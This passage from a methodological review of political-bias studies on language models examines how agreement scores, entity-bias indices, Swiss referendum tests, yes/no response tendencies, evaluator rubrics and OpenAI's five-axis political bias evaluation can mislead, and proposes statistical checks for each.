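A simple check would be to add two artificial voters to the same map, one that votes at random and one that always votes "for". If the models landed near either one, their positions would reveal little about their politics. Sorting the motions by subject would show whether progressive and traditional votes cancel each other out.

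Chen and colleagues conclude that models in all three countries combine centre-left economics with liberal-progressive social values. The Dutch coordinates do not support the claim about social values, but the Norwegian ones fit it better, since the models there are closer to Labour, the Socialist Left, the Red Party and the Greens.

In Spain the models form an almost straight diagonal line between the moderate left and the centre. This could reflect real differences in ideology, or just differences in how often the models vote "for". Models that ignored what they were voting on and differed only in that rate would also fall roughly on a line, running from the constant "against" voter to the constant "for" voter. The pattern may also come from the Spanish parties. If those further right on economics are also more traditional, the regression will tend to place any voter along that diagonal.

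Results from different countries are hard to compare, as with the German and Danish questionnaires, and here different experts also rated each country's parties. Far-right parties in different countries can hold different economic positions. Rovny and colleagues, for example, describe Spain's Vox as decisively further right on economics than the Dutch PVV.

### How certain the votes are

At temperature zero, a model that gives "for" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% cast the same vote. To recover the difference, Chen and colleagues calculated a certainty score from the probabilities of the two permitted words:

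certainty = max(P_for, P_against) / (P_for + P_against)

The score runs from 0.5, when the two words are equally likely, to 1. If a model gives "for" a probability of 0.72 and "against" 0.08, its certainty is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other words and is not part of the calculation. A model with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 would therefore also score 0.9, even though it would most probably have given another answer, perhaps a refusal. Reporting the sum of the two probabilities alongside the score would reveal such cases.

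The two OpenAI models had certainty scores close to 1 on most motions in all three countries. Llama 3 8B's scores were fairly high, while those of Llama 2 7B and most of the other small models were lower and more varied. The score measures how strongly a model prefers one word to another, whatever the reason, so a high score is not enough to show the strong and stable ideological commitments that Chen and colleagues infer from it. For example, a model that voted "for" on every motion with a probability of 0.99 would have a high certainty score without showing any ideology.

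The certainty score is more useful for deciding how much weight to give each vote. For example, a researcher could recalculate the agreement scores using only votes with a certainty above 0.9. If a model's leaning then disappeared, that leaning would have depended on near-ties.

### Adding a party's name to the motion

The last PoliBias test measures whether a model votes differently when told which party proposed a motion. The researchers changed the instruction to "Vote for or against the following motion from" a named party and left the motion's text unchanged. They repeated this for every party in the parliament, whether or not it had proposed the motion. For the Dutch data, this added more than 40,000 votes per model.

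The Entity Bias Index compares these votes with the ones the model cast when no party was named. With "for" coded as 1 and "against" as 0, the index for party x over n motions is:

EBI(x) = 100% × (1/n) × Σ (vote with party x named − vote with no party named)

Suppose a model votes on 1,000 motions and supports 600 of them when no party is named. When party x is named as the proposer, 60 votes change from "for" to "against" and 20 change the other way. The index is (20 − 60) / 1,000 = −4%, so naming the party lowers the model's support from 60% to 56%. If 60 votes had changed in each direction, the index would be zero despite 120 changed votes. Chen and colleagues report positive and negative bias separately, which makes such offsetting changes visible. Águila-7B, for instance, showed both kinds of bias towards most of the Spanish parties.

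The clearest result was a bias against right-wing parties. Most models supported Dutch motions less when the VVD, the SGP, the PVV or Forum for Democracy was named as the proposer. Naming the Conservatives or the Progress Party in Norway, or the PP or Vox in Spain, had the same effect. The effect was strongest in Llama 3 8B and the OpenAI models, and GPT-4o mini showed it in all three countries. Bias in favour of a party was generally weaker and followed ideology less closely. Llama 2 7B became more supportive when almost any Spanish party was named, and in the Netherlands it favoured the agrarian populist party BBB as well as left-wing parties.

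This design gives stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the agreement scores do, because it changes only the party name attached to each motion. A general tendency to vote "for" cannot by itself explain why naming the PVV lowers support more than naming the SP does, but it can make negative bias look larger than positive bias. If a model already supports 900 of 1,000 motions, naming a party can raise its support by at most 10 percentage points but can lower it by up to 90.

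Some of the shifts are also not specific to one party. Mistral-7B became less supportive when nearly any Norwegian party was named, and DeepSeek-7B did the same for nearly all Spanish parties. For such models, comparing the parties with each other is more informative than comparing each with zero. If the index is −9% for Vox and −7% for the Socialists, only the two-point difference suggests unequal treatment.

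Some changed votes may also not reflect bias. An operative clause that asks for "a review of asylum policy" could lead to looser or stricter rules, and the proposer's name is a reasonable clue to which one is meant. Restricting the test to motions with concrete, unambiguous demands would separate this inference from hostility to the party. Party names can affect a model in the same way when it grades another model's text.

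### Legislative votes and newer models

For newer models, the closest comparison is the congressional part of the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, which includes GPT 5.4 and Qwen 3.5. They told each model to vote as a member of the House of Representatives and left out committee and procedural votes because it is hard to give a model enough context for them.

Their map needs no expert ratings. A method called W-NOMINATE places voters who often vote alike close together, and researchers then interpret the axes by looking at who is where. The calculation included the models' votes along with those of 1,327 legislators, whereas Chen and colleagues left the models out of theirs. A Swiss study, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), also builds its map without expert ratings, using the questionnaire answers of 184 parliamentarians, but like Chen and colleagues it adds the models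 afterwards.

On the main axis of the American map, which separates the parties, the models spread across nearly the whole space between Democrats and Republicans. GPT 5.4, Qwen 3.5 35B and GLM 5 Turbo were among the closest to the Republicans, while Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 MoE were among the furthest to the left. On the second axis, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights, most models were more liberal than the median Democrat.

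Part of this spread may again come from voting habits. Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest model in the study, was the only one whose answers depended heavily on the order of the options, so its place at the liberal extreme may have little to do with the content of the bills.

How liberal a model was compared with the others also depended on the task. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models when it voted on bills, but one of the most liberal when it answered survey questions in the role of an ordinary voter. Phi 3.5 MoE shifted the other way, from one of the most liberal to one of the most conservative.

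Voting records can also test how well models predict politicians' votes. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models how individual members of the European Parliament had voted, and the predictions were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups than for others. The paper calls this a left-centrist bias. The difference in accuracy could also arise if those groups are easier to predict, for instance because their members vote together more often or support more of the proposals.

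## What party-based scores miss or distort

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, independent researcher Joel Barmettler gave language models a Swiss election questionnaire and then had leading models vote on real Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with the left on the questionnaire but with the centre on the referendums. It is therefore unclear how much a party-alignment score depends on the model and how much on the test.

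### One questionnaire and 48 referendums

Barmettler used 67 of the 75 questions that Smartvote prepared for the 2023 election to the National Council, the lower house of parliament, leaving out eight that ask people to divide up a budget. Each model received the questions in German, with arguments for and against, and chose one of Smartvote's four answers to each. Of 72 models, 66 gave enough answers to be useful. Barmettler compared these 66 with 184 members of the six main parties, using the squared agreement formula.

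The models agreed most with the Social Democrats (SP) and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP). But on a map built from the parliamentarians' answers, the average model was closest to the Green Liberals (GLP) and the centre party, Die Mitte. The Dutch voting data showed the same kind of mismatch between agreement and map position. Average agreement between leading models from 19 families was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% between two politicians from the same party. Neither a model's country of origin nor whether its weights were open predicted its position.

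Swiss citizens also vote directly on federal proposals, usually four times a year, and the government sends them a booklet about each one. Barmettler collected 48 votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked nine leading models to answer "yes" or "no" on each. The models received the official text in German, French, Italian or Romansh, at one of three lengths: a short summary, the summary with background, or the full booklet with both sides' arguments. The main results use the German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of them, which left eight usable models. Barmettler compared the models' answers with each party's official voting recommendation.

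To compare the two tests, Barmettler ordered the six parties from left to right and calculated a rank correlation between a party's place in that order and each model's agreement with that party. A value of −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right. The average over the eight models was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. The significance test gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with eight models, which means the correlation was higher on the referendums for all eight.

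From the questionnaire to the referendums, the models' agreement with the SP fell by 37 percentage points and with the Greens by 33, but with the centre-right FDP by only 6. The models agreed with the SP 4 points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

The positive correlation does not mean that the models became right-wing. None of the eight referendum correlations was significant on its own, and a rank correlation poorly describes agreement that peaks in the middle. If a model agreed most with Die Mitte, followed by the FDP, GLP, Greens, SP and SVP, its correlation would be only 0.09, although it clearly prefers the centre.

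Barmettler also found that a model's place on the questionnaire map did not predict whether it sided with the left or the right on the referendums (a correlation of −0.25, far from significant). This is weaker evidence than the common shift, because a correlation is hard to detect with only eight models clustered closely on the map.

### Competing explanations

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the questionnaire covers principles, while a referendum concerns a specific bill with specific costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties. A model that rejects more proposals when the costs are specified will therefore agree less with the left, even if its values stay the same. Researchers could test this explanation by looking for a similar shift in other countries.

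However, the contrast between abstract and concrete is less sharp than it sounds. One Smartvote question is whether Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is about as specific as many referendums. The two tests also cover different subjects, and one compares models with individual politicians' answers while the other compares them with official party recommendations. Giving the models the 48 referendum proposals again as questionnaire items with four possible answers would show how much of the shift comes from the format alone.

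Two other explanations fit the data poorly. Extra arguments cannot have moved the models to the centre, because the questionnaire prompts included arguments and the short referendum summaries did not. Each model also gave the same answer at all three text lengths on 81% to 96% of the votes. The change from four answer options to two probably lowered agreement with every party, so the size of the drops is uncertain. Barmettler argues, however, that the change could not have reversed their order.

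The models may also have followed the government. They agreed with the Federal Council's recommendations on 48% to 89% of the votes. Barmettler attributes the high figures to centrism, because the centrist models agreed about as often with Die Mitte. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, agreed with the Federal Council on 89.1% of the votes and with Die Mitte on 88.4%. But when the rates are this close, it is impossible to tell from the data whether a model was following the government or the party. The summaries came from the government's own booklet, so its wording could have influenced the models somewhat.

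#### Remembered results

GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority of Swiss voters on 47 of 48 proposals (97.9%). The model may simply have learned the results in training, since they were in the news for years.

Barmettler checked for this by comparing votes held before and after each model's release. Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, matched the outcome in 80% of the earlier votes and 75% of the later ones. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 75% to 62.5%. Neither drop is significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so the check could have detected only a very large effect. It is also of little use for GPT-5.4, which came out at the end of the period.

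Barmettler argues that even perfect memory of the results would not explain the shift towards the centre, because knowing which side won does not determine which party a model agrees with. That is true only if all parties win about equally often. If voters had followed the centre party's recommendation in 38 of the 48 votes and a left-wing party's in 22, a model that only recalled the results would agree 79% with the centre party and 46% with the left-wing one. Publishing how often each party was on the winning side would show how serious the problem is.

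Any older list of statements may be in a model's training data together with every party's reply, so the model may answer from memory. This is a smaller problem with obscure parliamentary motions, and researchers can avoid it with election questionnaires by running the test as soon as the parties publish their answers.

### Language and refusals

The same government published the booklets in all four languages, so the versions had unusually few other differences that could interfere with Barmettler's test of whether language matters. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all four languages, and how often it answered "yes" in each.

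| Model | Same answer in all four | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
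| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Llama approved nearly everything in Italian, and Mistral rejected most proposals in German but approved most of them in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. These differences more likely come from how well each model handles each language than from regional politics, since they did not follow the real voting divide between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland. Grok's fairly high consistency does not show that it has firm opinions, since a model that always said "no" would score 100%.

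Mistral's 82% also depends on how one counts refusals. The model declined to answer 42% of the short Romansh texts, so the figure is based on about 28 answers. Counting the refusals as "no" would reduce it to about 48%.

How often a model refused depended on the text as well as the language. Gemini refused nearly every vote when given the short German summary, but only 13% when given the full booklet. Grok refused more often with longer texts, at 50% to 73% of the votes in French and about a quarter in German. The prompt therefore partly determines which models appear in a study's results. If Barmettler had used the full booklet for the main comparison, Gemini would have been included and Grok would have had many gaps.

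### Models that prefer one answer

In the main German test, Grok voted "yes" on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Barmettler sorted the proposals by political direction to see whether ideology explained the few "yes" votes. A "yes" was progressive on 23 proposals and conservative on 17. Grok voted "no" on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral on 78% and 88%. Neither difference is significant, so both models rejected the two groups at similar rates.

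This is no-saying, and it can distort agreement scores as badly as yes-saying does. Suppose an opposition party votes for 80% of all motions, because it proposes many of them, and a governing party votes for 40%. Several voters without any political views would score as follows:

| Voter | Agreement with opposition party | Agreement with governing party |
|---|---|---|
| Always "for" | 80% | 40% |
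| "For" on a random 90% of motions | 74% | 42% |
| "For" on a random 50% of motions | 50% | 50% |
| Always "against" | 20% | 60% |

The first voter looks like a loyal member of the opposition and the last like a government supporter. In general, if a voter says "for" with probability p whatever the motion, and a party supports a share s of the motions, then:

agreement = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

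The difference in agreement between two parties is therefore:

gap = (2p − 1) × (s₁ − s₂)

A gap appears whenever the voter prefers one answer (p is not 0.5) and the parties differ in how much they support.

Under the formula, a tendency to say "no" also can't explain a large gap in Switzerland for the other six models, because their answers were too evenly split. They said "yes" to between 45% and 65% of the German proposals. Their move towards the centre must have come from the content of the proposals, the wording of the summaries or remembered results.

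Barmettler calls the behaviour of Grok and Mistral an aversion to change. That is possible for Grok, but for Mistral it is hard to reconcile with the Romansh results, because an aversion to change should appear in every language. Mistral may just have a bias towards the word "Nein".

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) shows how much question format alone can change a model's answers. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts. Braun tested whether five models do the same on tasks such as judging whether a contract clause is valid. Given a neutral choice between two labels in English, GPT-4o picked the second label in 37% of cases. When the choice became a yes-or-no question in which "no" stood for the second label, that share rose to 63%, and the other four models shifted in the same direction. Braun concludes that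 the models prefer to answer "no", whatever it means. The results for "do you disagree" fit this less well. In that version "no" stood for the first label, and all five models answered "no" less often than they had picked the first label in the neutral version. The models may instead have tended to reject whichever label the question proposed.

Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, and tested only legal texts. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier work that found the opposite tendency, toward saying yes. Researchers therefore cannot apply a standard correction and have to measure the tendency for each model, in each language and with the exact prompt they use.

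#### How to correct for it

The artificial voters suggested for the Dutch map are also an easy way to check agreement scores. In the Swiss data, the published scores of GPT-5.4 and Grok together imply that voters rejected 26 of the 48 proposals. An artificial voter that always said "no" would therefore have matched the outcome 54% of the time. Grok matched it 60.4% of the time, a difference of only three proposals.

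A model can score away from the centre even if it ignores what the questions say. For *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues worked out the hidden scoring of the Political Compass by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. A respondent who always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores exactly in the middle of the economic axis but 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the social one. Changing the order of the options removes this effect for a model that always picks the first one. It does not help with a model that always agrees, because the quiz scores the answer chosen, wherever it appears in the list.

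Adding the opposite of every motion removes the false preference in the example above. The voter that is always "for" then agrees with the opposition on 80% of the original motions and 20% of the reversed ones, and with the governing party on 40% and 60%, so its agreement with each averages 50%.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built this idea into a formula. For statements that lean in direction d, left or right, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree:

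bias(d) = share agreeing − share disagreeing

total = (bias(right) − bias(left)) / 2

The total runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 in both directions, so its total is zero. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and rejects 20%, which gives a left bias of 0.5. If it agrees with 40% of the right-wing statements and rejects 50%, its right bias is −0.1, and its total is (−0.1 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.3.

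The weak point is the reversal of statements, because the reversed version may not be a true opposite. One of the original statements is that it is good to have a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. GPT-4 reversed this to say that it is crucial to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to the people. Someone who doesn't think leaders matter much, for example, could reject both. Two of the researchers also had to label each statement as left or right, a judgement that comparison with party positions was supposed to avoid.

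The items can be split into groups without rewriting them. Barmettler split them by political direction. One could also calculate a model's agreement with a party separately for the motions the party supported and those it opposed, then average the two figures. A model that always votes "for" would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so its average would be 50% with every party. This would be easy to add to any of the studies that use voting records.

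### Forced choice and rewording

Nearly all these tests make the model choose an answer. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass with the usual four options, but didn't instruct them to pick one. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to in about a quarter of cases. Most of the invalid answers that the researchers read gave arguments for both sides. The researchers also tried prompts meant to force a choice, including one that said the user would otherwise lose their job. With these prompts, GPT-3.5 usually chose an option, but GPT-4 hardly ever did.

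The wording of the question mattered too. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" a proposition, moved it further on the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. When GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model wrote short opinion pieces instead of choosing an option, their usual answers changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 and 23 of the 62 propositions, respectively, and never from disagreement to agreement. Real changes in opinion should go in both directions, so much of this shift may come from a tendency to agree in the multiple-choice format or to disagree in the essays.

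These models are now several generations old. Röttger and colleagues expected later ones to be more stable, and there is some evidence that they are. Aldahoul and colleagues gave 33 models several wordings of their survey prompt and compared each model's answers across the wordings, using a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. The average was about 0.7. They describe the positions as essentially unaffected by the wording, which slightly overstates the stability. For a model that supports and opposes equal numbers of proposals, 0.7 means that about 15% of the answers changed, or about 14 of the 92.

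A common defence is that rewording shifts all models together, so their ranking stays the same even if their scores change. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models on three political questionnaires. According to Barmettler's summary, the choice of model accounted for over 90% of the variation in their results and the phrasing for less than 2%.

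*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) reports almost the reverse. The context in the prompt explained 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the social one, while the model explained less than 3%. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a factor explains more of the variation when researchers vary it more. The second study deliberately used contexts from across the political spectrum, whereas rewording a question keeps its political content the same. Rankings probably hold up under small changes of wording, but not when a user or developer gives the model a political role.

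Even a hint about who is asking may change a model's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six leading models all leaned left on three questionnaires under the standard prompt, but their answers shifted strongly when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. A default prompt that doesn't identify the user may still suggest one, such as an academic running a survey.

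The ranking of models can also change with the test used. Faulborn and colleagues asked 11 models for their views on statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They asked about each statement in 30 ways, combining ten introductions with three versions of the statement. The two tests' rankings of the models had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.6 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones. This means that, of the 55 pairs of models, roughly 11 were in opposite order on culture and 8 on economics.

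GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues attribute this to the framing of the statements, but a model that tends to agree with any statement would give the same two answers.

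The wording of the introduction mattered most for base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Llama 2 7B was moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond". The chat versions stayed on the left throughout, and none of the 11 models was clearly on the right. The evidence for a left-wing lean is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size or for the ranking of the models.

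### What an average hides

Strong positions that cancel out in a model's average can still matter to its users. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. A user who asks about the police could not predict that conservative slant from the model's average.

Liberal and conservative extremes don't cancel out evenly, however. Across all combinations of model and issue, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The liberal extremes were mostly on healthcare, public spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models were between the two parties. Some models do have offsetting extremes, but the typical model leans left, strongly on some issues and weakly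 on others.

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured how mixed each model's answers were. They coded conservative answers as 1 and liberal ones as −1 and calculated the variance, which is 0 if every answer is on the same side and 1 if they split evenly. The median American voter scored 0.79, which means about 27% of their answers were on the less common side. The models averaged 0.60, or about 18%, almost the same as strong partisans.

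On Supreme Court cases, coded in a similar way by which party's appointees a model sided with, the median model scored 0.99, an almost perfectly even split. The researchers suggest this is because the text of a case rarely shows which side is the conservative one, a simpler explanation than an extreme mixture of opinions.

#### Not all items are equally informative

A simple agreement score gives each statement the same weight. If a questionnaire has six items on energy and one on pensions, energy counts six times as much as pensions. Items that sharply divide the parties also count the same as items that nearly all parties answer the same way.

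Unequal item weights can also distort scores. Debevc and colleagues found that only 18 of the Political Compass propositions affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score. To compensate, the test makes each economic item move its score more than twice as far as each social item. Random answers therefore scatter about 1.6 times as widely on the economic axis as on the social axis, and a model's economic position is less certain than it appears on the graph.

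Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and personality tests, estimates the weights from the data. In its basic form, the probability of a right-wing answer to an item is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's position from left to right, b is the position at which both answers are equally likely, and a is how sharply the item separates the two sides. Suppose two respondents at −1 and 1 answer an item with b = 0. If a is 2, they give the right-wing answer with probabilities of 12% and 88%, so the answer is strong evidence of a respondent's position. If a is 0.2, the probabilities are 45% and 55%, and the item is nearly useless. The method weights each answer by a when it estimates θ.

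In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to language models and added a separate step for refusals. They first modelled how likely a model was to avoid each of 105 questions, then estimated the political lean of the answers it gave. As reference points, they trained a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model. The ordinary versions avoided political questions more than they took sides. An agreement score that codes refusals as neutral would have counted this avoidance as centrism.

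The method needs many respondents who differ from one another. Wachter and colleagues collected 105 answers per question from each of six models, but repeated answers from one model don't count as independent respondents. The 10 or 15 parties in a parliament are also far too few to estimate a separate weight for each of thousands of motions, so Chen and colleagues condensed the votes first. Switzerland is a more promising place to try the method because it has 184 individual politicians on record.

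### What a party's vote stands for

Party-based scores rely on parties' recorded positions, which often differ from what the parties believe. A governing party may vote against a motion it likes because its coalition partner objects, and an opposition party may reject a sensible bill to embarrass the government. In Sweden, for example, three parties governed from 2022 to 2026 with the support of the Sweden Democrats under a written agreement (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). A vote under such an agreement may reflect the bargain more than the party's own preference.

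Coalition discipline can have a large effect on a party-based score. Suppose a governing party agrees with 60% of all motions but votes for only 40%, opposing the other 20% to preserve the coalition. A model that shared all the party's opinions would match only 80% of its votes, and might match an opposition party better. Questionnaire answers aren't bound by coalition discipline, but campaign tactics can still influence them. Comparing a party's answers with its later votes on the same subjects would give an idea of how much these pressures matter.

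The centre of a party system is also a political position. Die Mitte, the Swiss centre party, made recommendations on the referendums like the other parties, and a model that followed them every time would always side with one party. Barmettler compares the models' behaviour on the ballots to that of cautious civil servants. This comparison describes the models' position among the Swiss parties between 2021 and 2026, which would change if a large new party entered parliament. The Political Compass has an even older reference point, because its propositions have hardly changed since 2001.

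### From the ballot to the written answer

The largest gap is between the positions a model picks and the text it writes. People usually ask a chatbot to explain a proposal, summarise an article or draft a letter, and few ask it to choose "for" or "against" on a list of motions. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on the tasks people use them for and limiting conclusions to the setting tested. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the Political Compass because it makes large comparisons practical, but treats the results as positions on that test, not as evidence of free political reasoning.

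Party-based scores can help predict what a model will do in a similar task, such as filling in a voting advice application for a user. For other uses, researchers have to show that the scores predict the model's behavior, because two models that both vote against a rent freeze might write very different petitions for a tenant who wants one. To find any difference, researchers have to collect the petitions and decide how to score them.

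## Using a language model to grade single political answers

To compare petitions, explanations or pieces of advice, a researcher has to turn each text into a number. With an evaluator, this usually takes five steps:

1. Write a set of prompts, such as questions about immigration or taxes.
2. Send each prompt to the tested model, often several times, and save the answers.
3. Give the evaluator the rubric and one answer, usually together with the prompt.
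4. Extract the score from the evaluator's reply with a program.
5. Average the scores over all the answers.

The fourth step needs care because the evaluator also writes free text, in which a program can't reliably find a score, so researchers prescribe a format. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), the evaluator grades pairs of answers about countries in conflict. It has to score five kinds of bias from 0 to 3, support the scores with quotations, label refusals separately and return everything in a fixed layout that software can read. Without a separate label for refusals, an evaluator that rates answers on a left-to-right political scale may well give a refusal a zero, the same score as a balanced answer.

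Most rubrics ask for one of two kinds of score. A fault score measures how far an answer departs from a standard, for example by leaving out one side's arguments, and starts at zero. A left-right rating places the answer between two political sides, with zero in the middle. An invented example with three models shows why the choice matters when researchers average the scores:

| Model | Ratings of four answers | Average rating | Average distance from zero |
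|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −2, +2, −2, +2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

B and C have the same average rating, although all of B's answers are strongly slanted. A fault score works more like the last column. It would show that B is the worst model but not that A leans left.

### OpenAI's five-axis evaluation

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation uses fault scores. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five versions of a prompt: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. On border security, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control", and the charged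 liberal version is a question about "racist border militarization".

OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard of objectivity in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. It used these answers to develop the rubric and to check the evaluator's scores. The evaluator was GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies. OpenAI instructed it to list every problem it found on five axes, score each axis, and then give the whole answer a final score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The table shows the axes, with invented examples of faulty replies to the prompt about an invasion.

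| Axis | What it penalises | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view on political grounds | Putting "invaded" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Repeating and amplifying the user's stance | "Yes, this invasion has to be stopped" |
| Personal political expression | Presenting an opinion as the model's own | "I think the army should close the border" |
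| Asymmetric coverage | Giving one side's case when the user did not ask for only one | Listing only the arguments for sending troops |
| Political refusal | Declining to answer without a valid reason | "I can't discuss immigration" |

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that the instant and thinking versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the earlier models. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed "moderate bias" on charged ones. Their most common faults were stating opinions as their own, covering only one side and amplifying the user's slant. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

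The average score depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model scores 0.02 on the three milder versions of each topic and 0.20 on the two charged ones. Its average is 0.092, but it would be 0.038 if only one prompt in ten were charged. OpenAI included the charged prompts as a stress test, so the overall score doesn't estimate how much bias a typical user sees.

Even the reference answers did not score zero, which makes a percentage reduction hard to interpret. If they scored 0.05, for example, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would lower the score by 30% but remove more than half of the avoidable bias. The reference answers' score is therefore a more useful baseline than zero, if one accepts OpenAI's view of a good answer. OpenAI also supplied the prompts, the rubric, the evaluator and the tested models. GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers as well as the other models', so self-preference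 may have lowered its bias score.

#### Which side the faults favour

A model could get a final score of 0.1 because it regularly leaves out conservative arguments, or because it agrees with whoever is asking, favouring liberals in one conversation and conservatives in the next.

OpenAI's one clue about the direction of bias is that strongly charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. This suggests a lean to the left, with the models joining in more readily with angry liberals than with angry conservatives. The models would also have scored badly on the liberal prompts if they had lectured those users or refused to answer them, but this is less likely because invalidation and refusals were rare overall. The liberal prompts may also have been more provocative, as there is no objective measure of whether "racist border militarization" is as charged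 as "our country is being invaded".

Separate scores for each combination of axis and prompt slant would make the direction of bias clearer. For example, escalation on conservative prompts favours the right, while invalidation on the same prompts favours the left.

#### The estimate for real conversations

OpenAI also applied the evaluation to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about other things, and responses about recipes or spreadsheets count in the total. The figure is a product of two rates:

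share of all responses with bias = share that are political × share of political responses with bias

An overall bias rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses were biased if 1% of all responses dealt with politics, and 10% if only 0.1% did. OpenAI acknowledges that the low figure reflects the rarity of politically slanted questions as well as the models' behaviour. A user who wants to know how ChatGPT will handle a question about abortion needs the rate among political responses. The overall rate is more useful for estimating the total number of biased responses, which can still be large. For example, 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000.

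The evaluation covers text responses in American English and leaves out answers that use web search. OpenAI says early results show the same main axes of bias in other regions. That supports using the five categories elsewhere, but it does not mean the scores would be similar.

### After the Model Spec revision

OpenAI's later publications add little about how newer models score. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on October 20, still refers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no new figures. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes the models that took over ordinary ChatGPT conversations in August. The safety tests it reports cover disallowed content, teenage users, images and mental health, but not political bias.

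OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, on October 29, 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The revision could still affect future scores, because the reference answers that guided the rubric illustrate the older version. If OpenAI changes the rubric to match the new text, a lower score could come from a better model or from a more lenient rubric. Grading saved answers from older models with the new rubric would distinguish these two causes.

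A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec explains how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's understanding of what the user wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A fixed list of prompts cannot show how a real user's history affects political answers, so researchers have to test real users' accounts.

### The Princeton election audit

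Princeton researchers used this method in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions from their own accounts. Some questions were about the candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Others asked for voting advice, for example on behalf of a Texan who cares most about the cost of living.

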